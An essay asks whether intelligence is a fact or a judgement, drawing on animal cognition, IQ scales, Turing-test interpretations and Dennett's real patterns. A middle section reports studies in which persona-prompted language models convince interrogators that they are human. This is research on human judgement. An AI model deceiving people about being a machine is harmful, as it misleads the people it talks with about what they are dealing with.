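# Is intelligence a matter of fact or a matter of judgement?

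## What does it mean to ask whether intelligence has a ground truth?

Intelligence, in everyday use, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. People attribute it to one another, to animals and to machines, and psychologists have had a practical test for it since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their scale in France. Psychologists still disagree about what intelligence is, and philosophers disagree about what kind of statement "it is intelligent" is. Someone who says it may be reporting a ground truth, a fact that makes the judgement correct or incorrect whatever anyone thinks, or applying a standard that somebody chose. They may also be doing some of each, in which case the two parts need to be told apart.

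Cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, have large brains and flexible behaviour. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues ask in *Grow Smart and Die Young* why cephalopods evolved intelligence, taking it for granted that they did. Two biologists could watch the same octopus and agree on everything it does, including which problems it solves, how quickly it learns and what it forgets, yet disagree about whether it is intelligent. One might call it intelligent because it solves problems it has never met before. The other might reserve the word for creatures that reason about abstract relations, which neither has seen the octopus do. Watching it for another month will not settle their disagreement while they mean different things by "intelligent".

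Real disputes about animal minds often take this form, as the philosopher Alexandria Boyle points out in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science* (2023). Boyle discusses rats that free a trapped cagemate, though they gain nothing material and sometimes lose something by it. Researchers agree on what the rats did but disagree about whether it shows empathy. Sceptics want evidence that the rat is responding to the other's distress in particular, so that it would move away if that eased the distress. Optimists answer that people would fail the same test, since they hug upset friends who would rather not be touched.

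### Three questions in one

Asking whether the octopus's intelligence is a matter of fact means asking at least three things. Is intelligence all-or-nothing, or does it come in degrees? Is it a single thing, or does it have several dimensions? Does it exist independently of the people who judge it?

Ordinary properties differ in whether they come in degrees, whether they have several dimensions, and whether they depend on people's responses. No number is more prime than another, and whether seven is prime doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Temperature is graded, but a kettle at 80 °C is at that temperature whether or not anyone is there to observe it. Health has several dimensions. One person may have strong lungs and poor eyesight while another has the reverse, and these are facts about their bodies even if nothing in the two bodies settles who is healthier overall. Whether a joke is funny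 depends partly on whether people laugh, and a joke that delights a room of lawyers may fall flat with children. Philosophers call such a concept response-dependent, because the way specified observers respond under specified conditions partly determines its correct use.

So the fact that intelligence comes in degrees, or that it has several dimensions, does not show that it is a matter of judgement. Nor does a sharp boundary show that something is independent of human judgement. In many countries a person legally becomes an adult at midnight on their eighteenth birthday because legislators chose that age.

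People still have to use judgement if they want a yes or no about a graded property, because they must decide how much is enough, or if they want to combine several dimensions into one ranking, because they must decide how much each should count. Some comparative psychologists have proposed avoiding such decisions by asking which of a capacity's component mechanisms animals have, rather than whether they have the capacity. Boyle doubts that this would reduce disagreement much, since researchers can find it just as hard to agree on whether two species share a mechanism.

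### What "no fact of the matter" can mean

Doubters often say there is no fact of the matter about whether something is intelligent. They may mean any of three claims, and only the most radical implies that intelligence has no ground truth.

The mildest view is that there is no fact in borderline cases, where a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. A man with thin hair may be a borderline case of "bald", but a man with no hair at all is still bald. If "intelligent" is vague in this way, the octopus may be a borderline case, while a chimpanzee is clearly intelligent and a pebble clearly is not.

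A doubter may mean instead that there is no fact until somebody chooses a standard. For example, which mountain on Earth is tallest depends on how we measure height. Everest reaches highest above sea level, Mauna Kea in Hawaii rises farthest from base to summit, and the top of Chimborazo in Ecuador is farthest from the Earth's centre. Once we choose a measure, surveyors can still get the answer wrong. Boyle holds a similar view of animal minds. She argues that different sciences classify capacities differently, so whether rats share a human capacity has no answer until the person asking has a particular scientific domain in mind. Within that domain, it may be a substantive empirical question. She doesn't think the classification is arbitrary, because the right categories in a domain are the ones scientists need to predict and explain well, which include gold but not kitchen utensils.

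Another view is that there is no fact at all about whether something is intelligent, just as there is no fact about Hamlet's blood type. Shakespeare never gave him one, and no choice of standard would change that. On this view, calling an octopus intelligent only expresses admiration for it and doesn't describe it, correctly or incorrectly. Vague boundaries and competing standards aren't evidence for this, because many claims about baldness and mountain height are right or wrong even though baldness has no sharp boundary and height can be measured by different standards.

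### Sorting, comparing and measuring

The answer also depends on what sort of concept intelligence is. Philosophers of science, following Rudolf Carnap, distinguish three kinds of concept. Classificatory concepts divide things into those a word applies to and those it doesn't ("hot"), comparative concepts order things ("hotter than"), and quantitative concepts assign them numbers ("80 °C"). "The octopus is intelligent" is classificatory. "The octopus is more intelligent than the snail" is comparative, and it could be true even if nobody knew where to draw the line for "intelligent". Someone who gives the octopus a numerical score is claiming more still, and how much more depends on the scale.

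| Scale | What the numbers carry | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Mohs hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of gaps | *x* → *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, gaps and ratios | *x* → *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Mass in kilograms |

On the Mohs scale of hardness, topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but the difference in hardness between corundum and diamond is much larger than that between topaz and corundum. On the Celsius scale, equal gaps do mean equal differences in temperature, and they stay equal when 10, 20 and 30 °C are converted to 50, 68 and 86 °F. Ratios, however, depend on the unit. 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50, so it makes no sense to call a 20 °C day twice as hot as a 10 °C one. A ten-kilogram stone, by contrast, has twice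 the mass of a five-kilogram stone in any unit.

People can easily read too much into an IQ score. William Stern's original quotient was a child's mental age divided by the child's true age. Later testers multiplied the result by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Psychologists have since given up mental age. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain in *Universal Intelligence* that a modern score places a person on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, commonly in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. Someone who scores 115 is ahead of about 84 per cent of the comparison group, which is a fact about that person's standing in the group. The procedure does not guarantee that the step from 85 to 100 covers as much ability as the step from 100 to 115, and a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of 70. Legg and Hutter, two AI researchers, wanted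 to compare machines that might differ by many orders of magnitude, so they decided that they needed an absolute measure.

### A century of definitions

An intelligence scale has to measure something, and experts have never agreed on what. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published the views of fourteen leading investigators. According to Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, most of them equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities. Lewis Terman chose abstract thinking, others chose learning or adaptation, and some included qualities such as perseverance.

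The psychologist Edward Thorndike treated the boundary of intellect as partly a matter of convenience, but the pattern of abilities within it as a matter of evidence. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, he wrote that if people sorted human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and so on, they would agree in perhaps ninety per cent of cases, but very seldom if they tried to make the division absolute. He concluded that definitions here are pragmatic, and defined intellect as the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact. He also observed that the child who is best of a thousand at multiplying two-digit numbers mentally will not be the best at verbal puzzles, and that the correlations between intellectual tasks never reach 1.00. He valued a test score for how well it predicted a person's performance on other such tasks, which anyone can check.

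The psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986. In *A Framework for Understanding Conceptions of Intelligence*, Sternberg (1986) introduced the two dozen definitions they collected and a framework for organising them, which had fifty-five categories or combinations of categories. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998) report in *Human Abilities* that learning and adaptation were still important, and that metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself, had gained a new emphasis. Urbina and Dillon suspect that the experts disagreed more than they had the first time. Conceptions of intelligence vary even more beyond Western psychology. In the research that Sternberg and Kaufman review, Chewa adults in Zambia consider cooperativeness and obedience important to intelligence, and a Zimbabwean word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious,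 particularly in social relationships.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the largest collection, with some seventy definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. One psychologist defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", another as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter grant that it is difficult to argue that any one definition is objectively correct, but they think many of them express the same idea in different words. Most treat intelligence as a property of an agent dealing with an environment, tie it to success at some goal, and stress adapting to different goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter therefore summarise intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Other evidence of convergence comes from *Factor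 structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, which reports widespread, though not unanimous, agreement among experts since the mid-1990s that intelligence is a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly.

*Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) concludes that the definitions are not all about the same thing. Some concern acting rationally here and now, some add improvement over a lifetime through learning, and some take in much of the breadth of human intelligence, including language, feelings and social life. An example from Legg and Hutter's own *Universal Intelligence* supports this reading. A young child may rank above an adult if intelligence means the capacity to acquire new capacities, but will rank below the adult if it means the ability to deal with problems now. Two definitions that rank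 the same two people in opposite orders cannot be different wordings of one idea.

### Realism and pluralism

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, try to sort the resulting positions into two camps. *Intelligence realists* hold that intelligence is one real, universal capacity, that a single computational process constitutes it in every system, and that scientists can discover this process and meaningfully rank systems by how closely each approximates it. *Intelligence pluralists* reject all of this and hold that there are many context-bound capacities with no common measure. When AI models improve steadily with size, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better performance on particular tests. Oldenburg and colleagues treat the two views as ends of a continuum,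 with mixed positions in between. For example, a researcher might believe in a universal process but test one domain at a time because nobody yet has a workable universal test.

"Realism" here joins two claims, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. Oldenburg and colleagues admit in a footnote that the claims are separable, but say they keep them together because AI researchers tend to hold both. Anyone asking about ground truth has to separate them, as Sternberg rightly does in the textbook *Human Intelligence* by listing "is there such a thing?" and "is it one thing or many?" as different questions. Someone can believe that memory, spatial skill and planning are each as real as blood pressure without believing that a single capacity lies behind them. Someone else can accept one useful overall score but regard it as only a summary that psychologists constructed. Some people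 take this view of the g factor, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests.

Pluralists also tend to confuse whether intelligence is several capacities with whether it depends on the observer. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. The realist replies that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. The pluralist answers that "path planning" is a category human analysts impose on the ant. But the ant's method differs from landmark navigation whatever any analyst thinks, so the example is evidence for several real capacities. It doesn't show that the problem exists only from the observer's point of view, which would need a separate argument.

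Oldenburg and colleagues also use the octopus, much of whose neural processing takes place in its arms, to ask the realist whether it is the arm or the animal that is intelligent. The realist can fairly answer that one process can be spread across a body. Oldenburg and colleagues themselves raise a harder problem for pluralism. If intelligence is any strategy that lets a creature succeed in its own surroundings, then every surviving species has it, and the word no longer distinguishes between living things. Legg and Hutter joke that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Others might take this idea seriously. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* favours adaptive behaviour over IQ as the mark of intelligence, and recalls that Binet himself judged protozoa, which are single-celled organisms, to be intelligent.

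Oldenburg and colleagues suggest using other properties instead, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, or how efficient or innovative it is. A pluralist who would rather keep the word "intelligence" could require more than survival, for example that an individual change its behaviour in response to something new. But she would then have to justify applying that requirement to every creature, and it would begin to look like the common standard she rejected. She might do better to point out that a property everything has can still be useful for telling things apart, if they have it to different degrees. Every stone has mass, and the concept is useful because some stones have more of it than others. This reply requires comparing species, which full pluralism rules out. Only a milder pluralist can use it, one who will compare an octopus with a crow at learning or memory but won't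 say which is more intelligent overall.

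## Is something intelligent only because observers judge it so?

The variety of animals' capacities is not enough to show that intelligence depends on the observer. The mathematician Alan Turing sketched another argument for that view in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He called intelligence an "emotional concept", and wrote that how intelligent we consider something's behaviour depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He thought we are unlikely to see intelligence in something if we can explain and predict what it does, or if we see little plan in it. So one person may consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not.

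Turing had tried something like this with chess. Programmable computers were scarce, so he used what he called a paper machine, a person who follows a written set of rules with pencil and paper. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the set-up, which involves three people, in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (2020). A and C are rather poor chess players, and B, who should know some mathematics, operates the paper machine. C plays an opponent in another room, either A or the paper machine, and may find it hard to tell which, since C sees only legal moves. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) suggests that chess suits the purpose because its formal rules make human and machine behaviour comparable.

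B sees the same moves as C, but B has worked out each one by following the rules on the desk. C may feel that they are facing an opponent with plans. Turing wrote that playing such a machine gives a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive.

It is less clear what follows from this. Turing's sentence is about what people *regard* as intelligent, and people once regarded whales as fish without making them so. Wheeler, in *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), reads "regard" as "rightly regard" to get a claim about what *is* intelligent. Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning his readers against prejudice. Proudfoot replies in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) that Turing used "emotional" in three senses, which she had distinguished in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (2014). He called some objections to thinking machines "purely emotional", meaning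 irrational, and he joked about "emotional" signals that reward or punish a learning machine. She argues that an emotional concept, in the third sense, is one whose application depends partly on the observer's reactions. She is right that the word need not mean "biased". But people who are tempted to imagine something are usually wrong, so Turing's wording doesn't settle the matter. The view Proudfoot finds in Turing is worth examining whether or not he held it.

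### What the interrogator is for

Turing's better-known test, from his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", starts as a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, whom she knows only as X and Y. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator identify them correctly. Then a computer takes the man's part and tries to pass as human, against a human rival. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when the man played. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) scores the game by this comparison. People often quote a different pass mark, based on five minutes of questioning and a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that those figures belong to Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

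Most readers have taken the test to be behaviourist. On this reading, a machine is intelligent if it converses as an intelligent being would, whatever goes on inside it. The philosopher James Moor takes passing the test to be inductive evidence of thinking. We believe other people think because thinking is part of our best explanation of what they do, and a machine that passed would give us similar grounds for believing that it processes information in the right way. On both readings, intelligence depends on facts about the machine, which the interrogator only helps to detect. On Proudfoot's reading, intelligence is response-dependent, meaning that the interrogator's reaction is part of what makes the machine intelligent.

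She argues that a behaviourist can't explain the test's design. A behaviourist could simply set the machine a series of tasks, without hiding a human in the other room, requiring the machine to deceive, or testing an interrogator who may be gullible. A behaviourist could reply that no list of tasks covers everything people talk about, that a person is the best available instrument for telling whether a conversation makes sense, and that the hidden human is a control. That would explain much of the design, but not Turing's remark that the observer's state of mind matters as much as the object's properties.

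The inductive reading fits badly with a 1952 BBC radio discussion in which Turing's colleague Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody may "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". Proudfoot says Turing agreed, while Wheeler says only that Turing didn't object. On either account, Turing didn't say that he wanted to find out about the method, though this would have been a natural moment to do so.

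### Which judges, in which conditions

Philosophers state the general idea as a schema:

*x* is *F* if and only if observers *O* judge *x* to be *F* in conditions *C*.

A tomato, for instance, is red if and only if people with normal sight see it as red in good light. Defenders usually add that the schema is true a priori, meaning that anyone who understands the concept of red can know it without examining any tomatoes.

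Proudfoot's version for computers is narrower. A computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator who plays an unrestricted imitation game with it in the actual world. "Unrestricted" means that the interrogator may raise almost any subject, and "average" means that she is not an expert on machines. The machine "appears intelligent" if it fools her at least as often as the man did in the original game. The words "in the actual world" exclude machines that are only logically possible, such as a lookup table that stores a reply to every conceivable conversation. Proudfoot writes "if" rather than "if and only if" because Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail. Her criterion therefore leaves open whether an octopus, which cannot play the game, is intelligent.

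On this view, not just any judgement can make something intelligent. A child who thinks her doll is clever doesn't make it clever, because she isn't judging it under the conditions the schema requires. Even a majority of the public may be wrong. Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, as Proudfoot recalls in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*. The game also guards against bias. The interrogator can't see the machine, so its looks don't count against it. If she tends to attribute minds to everything, she will attribute one to both contestants and still have to choose between them. In the early contests for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for chatbots, judges were so afraid of embarrassing themselves that they would rather mistake a person for a machine than a machine for a person.

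Turing didn't want to rely on one judge. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) quotes his 1952 proposal that a jury should judge repeatedly, sometimes with a real man as the contestant, so that its members couldn't just say "It must be a machine" every time. A single juror can then be mistaken, in the sense of departing from what such juries generally decide.

Some choices of *O* and *C* make the schema uninformative. Suppose *O* are the people who are good at recognising intelligence, and *C* are whatever conditions help them do it. The schema is then certain to be true, but only because it would be true of anything. A number is prime if and only if people who are good at recognising primes, in conditions that help them, judge it to be prime, but that doesn't show that seven is prime because of our judgements. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls such formulations "whatever-it-takes" ones.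 To avoid them, a defender of the schema has to describe the judges without using the idea of intelligence. The description "not an expert about machines" does this.

It is harder to say why average interrogators should be the judges who count. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), Turing left out experts because he expected them to explain intelligence away, a bias opposite to the public's tendency to imagine it too readily. But a bias is a tendency to get something wrong, so if experts are biased about intelligence, there seems to be a fact about it that they misjudge. The average interrogator then seems to recognize that fact more reliably than experts do, rather than to create it.

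### Could all the judges be wrong?

Wheeler bases his objection to Proudfoot on this point. He accepts that Turing held a response-dependent view of intelligence but distinguishes two models of response-dependence.

On the *transparency model*, having the property just is producing the response. To be red is to look red to normal people in good light. Someone can misjudge a jacket's color under a yellow street lamp, but normal people in good light can't all be wrong. Applied to intelligence, the model implies that a machine is intelligent once average interrogators have taken it for a human often enough, and that no later discovery about its workings could show otherwise.

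On the *reference-fixing model*, people's responses only help to pick out a kind of thing, and don't determine what belongs to it. People first picked out water by its look, feel and taste. They assumed that these signs had a common cause, which turned out to be H₂O, and whether something is water now depends on its chemistry. So everyone can be wrong, either by including things that don't belong to a kind or by leaving out things that do. Fool's gold produces the same response as gold but is a different substance. Wright imagines a tiny sample of H₂O in Siberia that never looks or feels like water to anybody but is still water. Wheeler suggests that when interrogators judge a machine intelligent, it provisionally falls under the concept of intelligence, on the presumption that it shares some underlying nature with other intelligent things. If it doesn't, we may take the verdict back. He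 thinks this nature would be a pattern of computation rather than a physical make-up, since creatures made of quite different materials might share it.

Proudfoot declines to say whether response-dependence applies to the concept of intelligence or to the property, because she thinks it anachronistic to ask this of Turing. Wheeler replies that her own argument commits her to transparency, because she denies that a machine's inner computation is evidence of its intelligence. He thinks reference-fixing serves Turing better, and his best reason is that it better explains how an expert can be wrong. Turing evidently thought that an expert who refuses to call a machine intelligent merely because she understands its program is making a mistake. On the reference-fixing model, she has missed a fact about the machine, whereas on the transparency model her mistake can only be that she disagrees with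 people who know less than she does.

Wheeler also worries that the transparency model may be circular. Explaining redness by red sensations is harmless because the sensations are not themselves red, but a judgement is itself an exercise of intelligence. This worry seems less serious, since an experimenter can count an interrogator's wrong guesses without first deciding whether the interrogator is intelligent, just as a lexicographer can define "word" in words. However, the count measures how often people take the machine for a human, which may not be the same as how often they find it intelligent.

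The reference-fixing model also has difficulties. If the things that strike us as intelligent have no common computational pattern, as pluralists expect, then the model yields no single answer about what intelligence is, much as jewellers' word "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. Wheeler leaves open which pattern it might be, so nobody can yet use the model to overturn a judgement about whether something is intelligent. He also concedes that the model probably gives up the a priori truth of the schema, since our reactions to a thing may not match its underlying nature. This is a large concession, because if a pattern of computation makes a machine intelligent, then intelligence has a ground truth, and human responses only settle what the word refers to. Someone who wants to say that things are intelligent *because* we judge them so needs the transparency model, along with its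 consequence that the right judges can't all be wrong.

### What the interrogators respond to

That consequence is open to a kind of test, because machines now pass. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online participants. In each game an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The machines included three language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Two of the models played both with minimal instructions and with a "persona" prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. In 1,023 games, interrogators chose the machine as the human this often:

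| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would choose the machine half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people it played against. In a later study with 15 minutes per game, interrogators chose the newer GPT-5 in 59 per cent of games and ELIZA in 17 per cent. The ELIZA figures show that the interrogators weren't simply guessing.

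Jones and Bergen didn't run the game in which a man imitates a woman, so they didn't apply Proudfoot's pass mark exactly. But GPT-4.5 would fall short of it only if men convinced interrogators that they were the woman more than 73 per cent of the time, with the woman there to contradict them, which seems unlikely. By Proudfoot's criterion, then, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt was very probably intelligent.

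One can accept that result, and many people would call GPT-4.5 intelligent on other grounds, but the way interrogators reached their verdicts is a problem. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reason they gave most often was the witness's writing style, such as a typo. Some judged ELIZA human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. One of the reasons most often linked to a correct verdict was that a witness didn't know something any AI should know. ELIZA, which follows a simple script, did about as well as GPT-4o, which could answer questions on almost any subject.

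Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to match her idea of a machine. A lack of intelligence might have given a machine away in 1950, whereas too much knowledge may do so now. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" and that the models won by making mistakes as a person would.

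The persona prompt shows especially clearly that seeming human is different from seeming intelligent. It roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success without teaching the model any mathematics or giving it any new ability to reason. Technically, this doesn't refute Proudfoot's criterion, which is only a sufficient condition, so a machine can fail it and still be intelligent. She could also say that the thing judged is the model together with its prompt. But it would be strange if an instruction to use slang determined whether a machine counts as intelligent or its status remains open.

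A defender could ask interrogators directly whether the thing they are talking to is intelligent. Their response would then fit the schema again, but the game's protections would be lost. If a judge is no longer trying to pick out a human, nothing stops her from seeing minds everywhere, or from refusing to see one in anything made of silicon.

### Withdrawing the word

Turing described this refusal in the 1952 broadcast. When a machine does what people had thought only a mind could do, he remarked, they look at its method, find it "really rather base", and say that they wouldn't call it thinking. This is now known as the *AI effect*. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* defines it as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to reclassify the task once a machine succeeds. Its counterpart is the *ELIZA effect*, the readiness to see a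 mind in a simple program. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave an example of the AI effect in February 1996, the month in which the computer Deep Blue first won a game against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he "used to think chess required thought" but now realised that it didn't.

Understanding a method isn't enough, by itself, to make whoever uses it unintelligent. Turing said one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes "that we don't understand", but this would be hopeless as a serious definition. If neuroscientists one day explained every step by which a mathematician reached a theorem, they would have shown how she thought of it, and nobody should conclude that she hadn't been thinking.

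Yet people who stop calling a machine intelligent when they learn how it works aren't always being unfair. Someone who loses at chess to a stranger will reasonably suppose that the stranger can also plan a journey and learn another game. If she learns that a chess program wins by examining enormous numbers of positions and can do nothing else, she no longer has grounds to suppose the same of it. She has learned a fact about the program's range that would be true even if she had never found out. But if a machine can still do everything she expected of it, and she stops calling it intelligent only because its steps now look mechanical, she has learned nothing that counts against its abilities.

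Proudfoot's schema has trouble with both cases. It gives the decision to people who don't know how the machine works, so it excludes good reasons for withdrawing the word "intelligent" along with bad ones. What ordinary people know also keeps changing. Nobody in 1950 had talked to a chatbot, but *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen 2026) reports a Turing test in Finland for which 55 of the 66 people who registered already used language models. If the average interrogator becomes harder to impress, a machine could stop meeting the criterion without any change in the machine. A defender can say that only the judges of 2026 count, much as a theorist of colour can define colours by human eyes as they actually are, but she then has to explain what was special about 2026.

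So far, ordinary familiarity with AI seems to have made little difference to who gets fooled. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted how well interrogators told people from machines. But they didn't specifically recruit experts, and the AI effect occurs mostly after people learn that they are dealing with a machine. An expert might take GPT-4.5 for a student, then deny that it was ever intelligent after learning the truth.

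### Who is a normal judge?

Colour is a good case for response-dependence because people with normal sight largely agree about which samples match when they see them in the same light. Lay judges of intelligence agree much less. When Robert Sternberg and his colleagues asked Americans in 1981 what an intelligent person is like, the answers centred on practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. In eastern Zambia in the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Serpell asked Chewa adults which child from their own village they would choose for an imagined task, such as going for help in an emergency. Their choices had little to do with the children's scores on cognitive tests. The Chewa word *nzelu*, which Serpell compared with "intelligence", covers cleverness but also the responsibility to put it to good use, so a quick child who can't be trusted with an errand might impress an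 American tester but fall short of *nzelu*.

It is partly right to say that Chewa villagers and American testers have different concepts, and so don't disagree. Each concept could still be response-dependent within its own community. But then "normal judge" no longer picks out anyone in particular. A theorist could choose the judges of one culture, but would have to justify that choice to the others. She could average over all of them, but perhaps nobody uses the resulting concept. Or she could speak of intelligence by Chewa standards and by American ones, but then there is no single thing whose nature the schema explains. The overlap between the concepts doesn't solve this problem, because when a clever child is irresponsible, the theorist still has to decide whether responsibility counts.

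The Finnish test shows how much judges' culture and beliefs can affect their answers to even the simpler question of who is human. Segersven and Henttonen expected OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to do badly, because models learn from less Finnish text than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. That is too few verdicts to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but the 178 judgements the same people made during the games were just as evenly split. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human. In the 23 exchanges where they explicitly relied on it, they were right twice and wrong 15 times, because the model had usually written the colloquial answer. They went wrong because their idea of what machines can do with Finnish was outdated, not because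 they lacked knowledge of the language.

Segersven and Henttonen accordingly treat the test as a measure of whether someone can pass as a member of a particular social world. Sociologists had used the same kind of game with people long before. In one earlier study, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns, but that is no reason to think they were less intelligent.

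Judges from the same country can disagree too. The San Diego undergraduates identified LLaMa without its persona as a machine well above chance, but under the same five-minute rules the online participants did not. An experimenter can predict either group's verdict wrongly and discover the mistake by running the test, but no further experiment of this kind would show which group's verdict makes a machine intelligent.

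## Can a description depend on the observer and still be true?

Observers can also matter in a milder way, by choosing how to describe something, but not whether the description is true. A sailor's chart of the Maine coast shows depths and rocks, and a driver's map of the same coast shows roads. Each mapmaker chose what to leave out, but a chart with a rock in the wrong place is still wrong.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought describing minds is something like this. *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether a woman has a certain belief is like whether she has a virus, an objective internal fact that observers can guess well or badly. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, like whether she has style or talent. Dennett wanted a position in between. He wrote mainly about belief, but his argument bears on intelligence too, since people usually judge how intelligent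 something is by how sensibly it acts on what it seems to know and want.

### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett distinguishes three *stances*, or strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes it will do what it was built to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as having beliefs and goals and expects it to act sensibly given them.

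A thermostat can be described in three ways. The physical description is that a metal strip bends as it cools until it touches a contact. The design description is that the device turns on the heating when the room falls below a set temperature. Dennett allows the intentional stance even here, and *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the resulting description, in which the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. All three descriptions lead to the same prediction, and the intentional one is the longest.

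The intentional stance saves a great deal of work in predicting what a chess program will do. Nobody could predict its next move by tracing currents through its transistors, and working through its code by hand would take far too long. But an ordinary player can assume that the program knows the rules and wants to win, and then look for a good move. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains that we adopt this stance because it works and the others wouldn't work so well. Dennett reckons that it usually rules out about ninety per cent of the legal moves, leaving three out of thirty, for example. The prediction may still fail, because the program may have a bug or simply play badly. Where the stances disagree, a physical prediction overrides a design one, and a design prediction overrides an intentional one, if it is practical to work them out.

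The "unity condition" in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests why the intentional stance is more justified for animals than for thermostats. An animal looks for food in many different ways, set off by different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those pieces of behaviour. They are united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. In a thermostat, one mechanism, the bending strip, already explains all the behaviour, so saying that the thermostat "wants" 65 degrees does not unify it any further.

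### When is a pattern really there?

A useful description might still be a fiction. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test for telling when it isn't. He printed small pictures of 900 dots, all made by the same instruction (ten black dots, ten white dots, and so on) but with different amounts of random error. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one to record whether each dot is black or white. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than this dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

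The arithmetic is easier with 1,000 dots. The regular pattern itself takes perhaps 30 bits to state. Now flip some of the dots at random. Anyone who wants to rebuild the row exactly needs the pattern and also the exceptions. The obvious way to give these is to list their positions, at 10 bits each, but 250 exceptions would then cost 2,500 bits, far more than the original dots. A better code gives short descriptions to common events and longer ones to rare events. If *p* is the proportion of dots flipped, the best such code needs on average

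*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per dot. When *p* is 1 per cent, each of the ten flipped dots costs about 6.6 bits and each of the other 990 about 0.0145, or 81 bits in all.

| Dots flipped | Bits to specify the exceptions | Saving, before stating the pattern | Dots wrong if we ignore the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 919 | about 10 |
| 25% | 811 | 189 | about 250 |
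| 50% | 1,000 | 0 | about 500 |

At 50 per cent noise, the pattern is gone. The colour of every dot is random, and describing the row as "the regular pattern, with these exceptions" takes slightly longer than listing the dots one by one. Dennett made one of his pictures this way, and he declines to say that the pattern is still in it but indiscernible.

The sender and receiver need a system that could name any row they might meet. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rows, so a typical name would be about as long as the row itself. They therefore can't generally shorten the message by giving a random row a short name, such as "Fred", and sending that instead.

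The row has a short description whether or not anyone notices the pattern. If we write each group of four dots as a letter or digit, people will probably miss the pattern, but the same short description still exists. Creatures with other senses might notice regularities that we miss.

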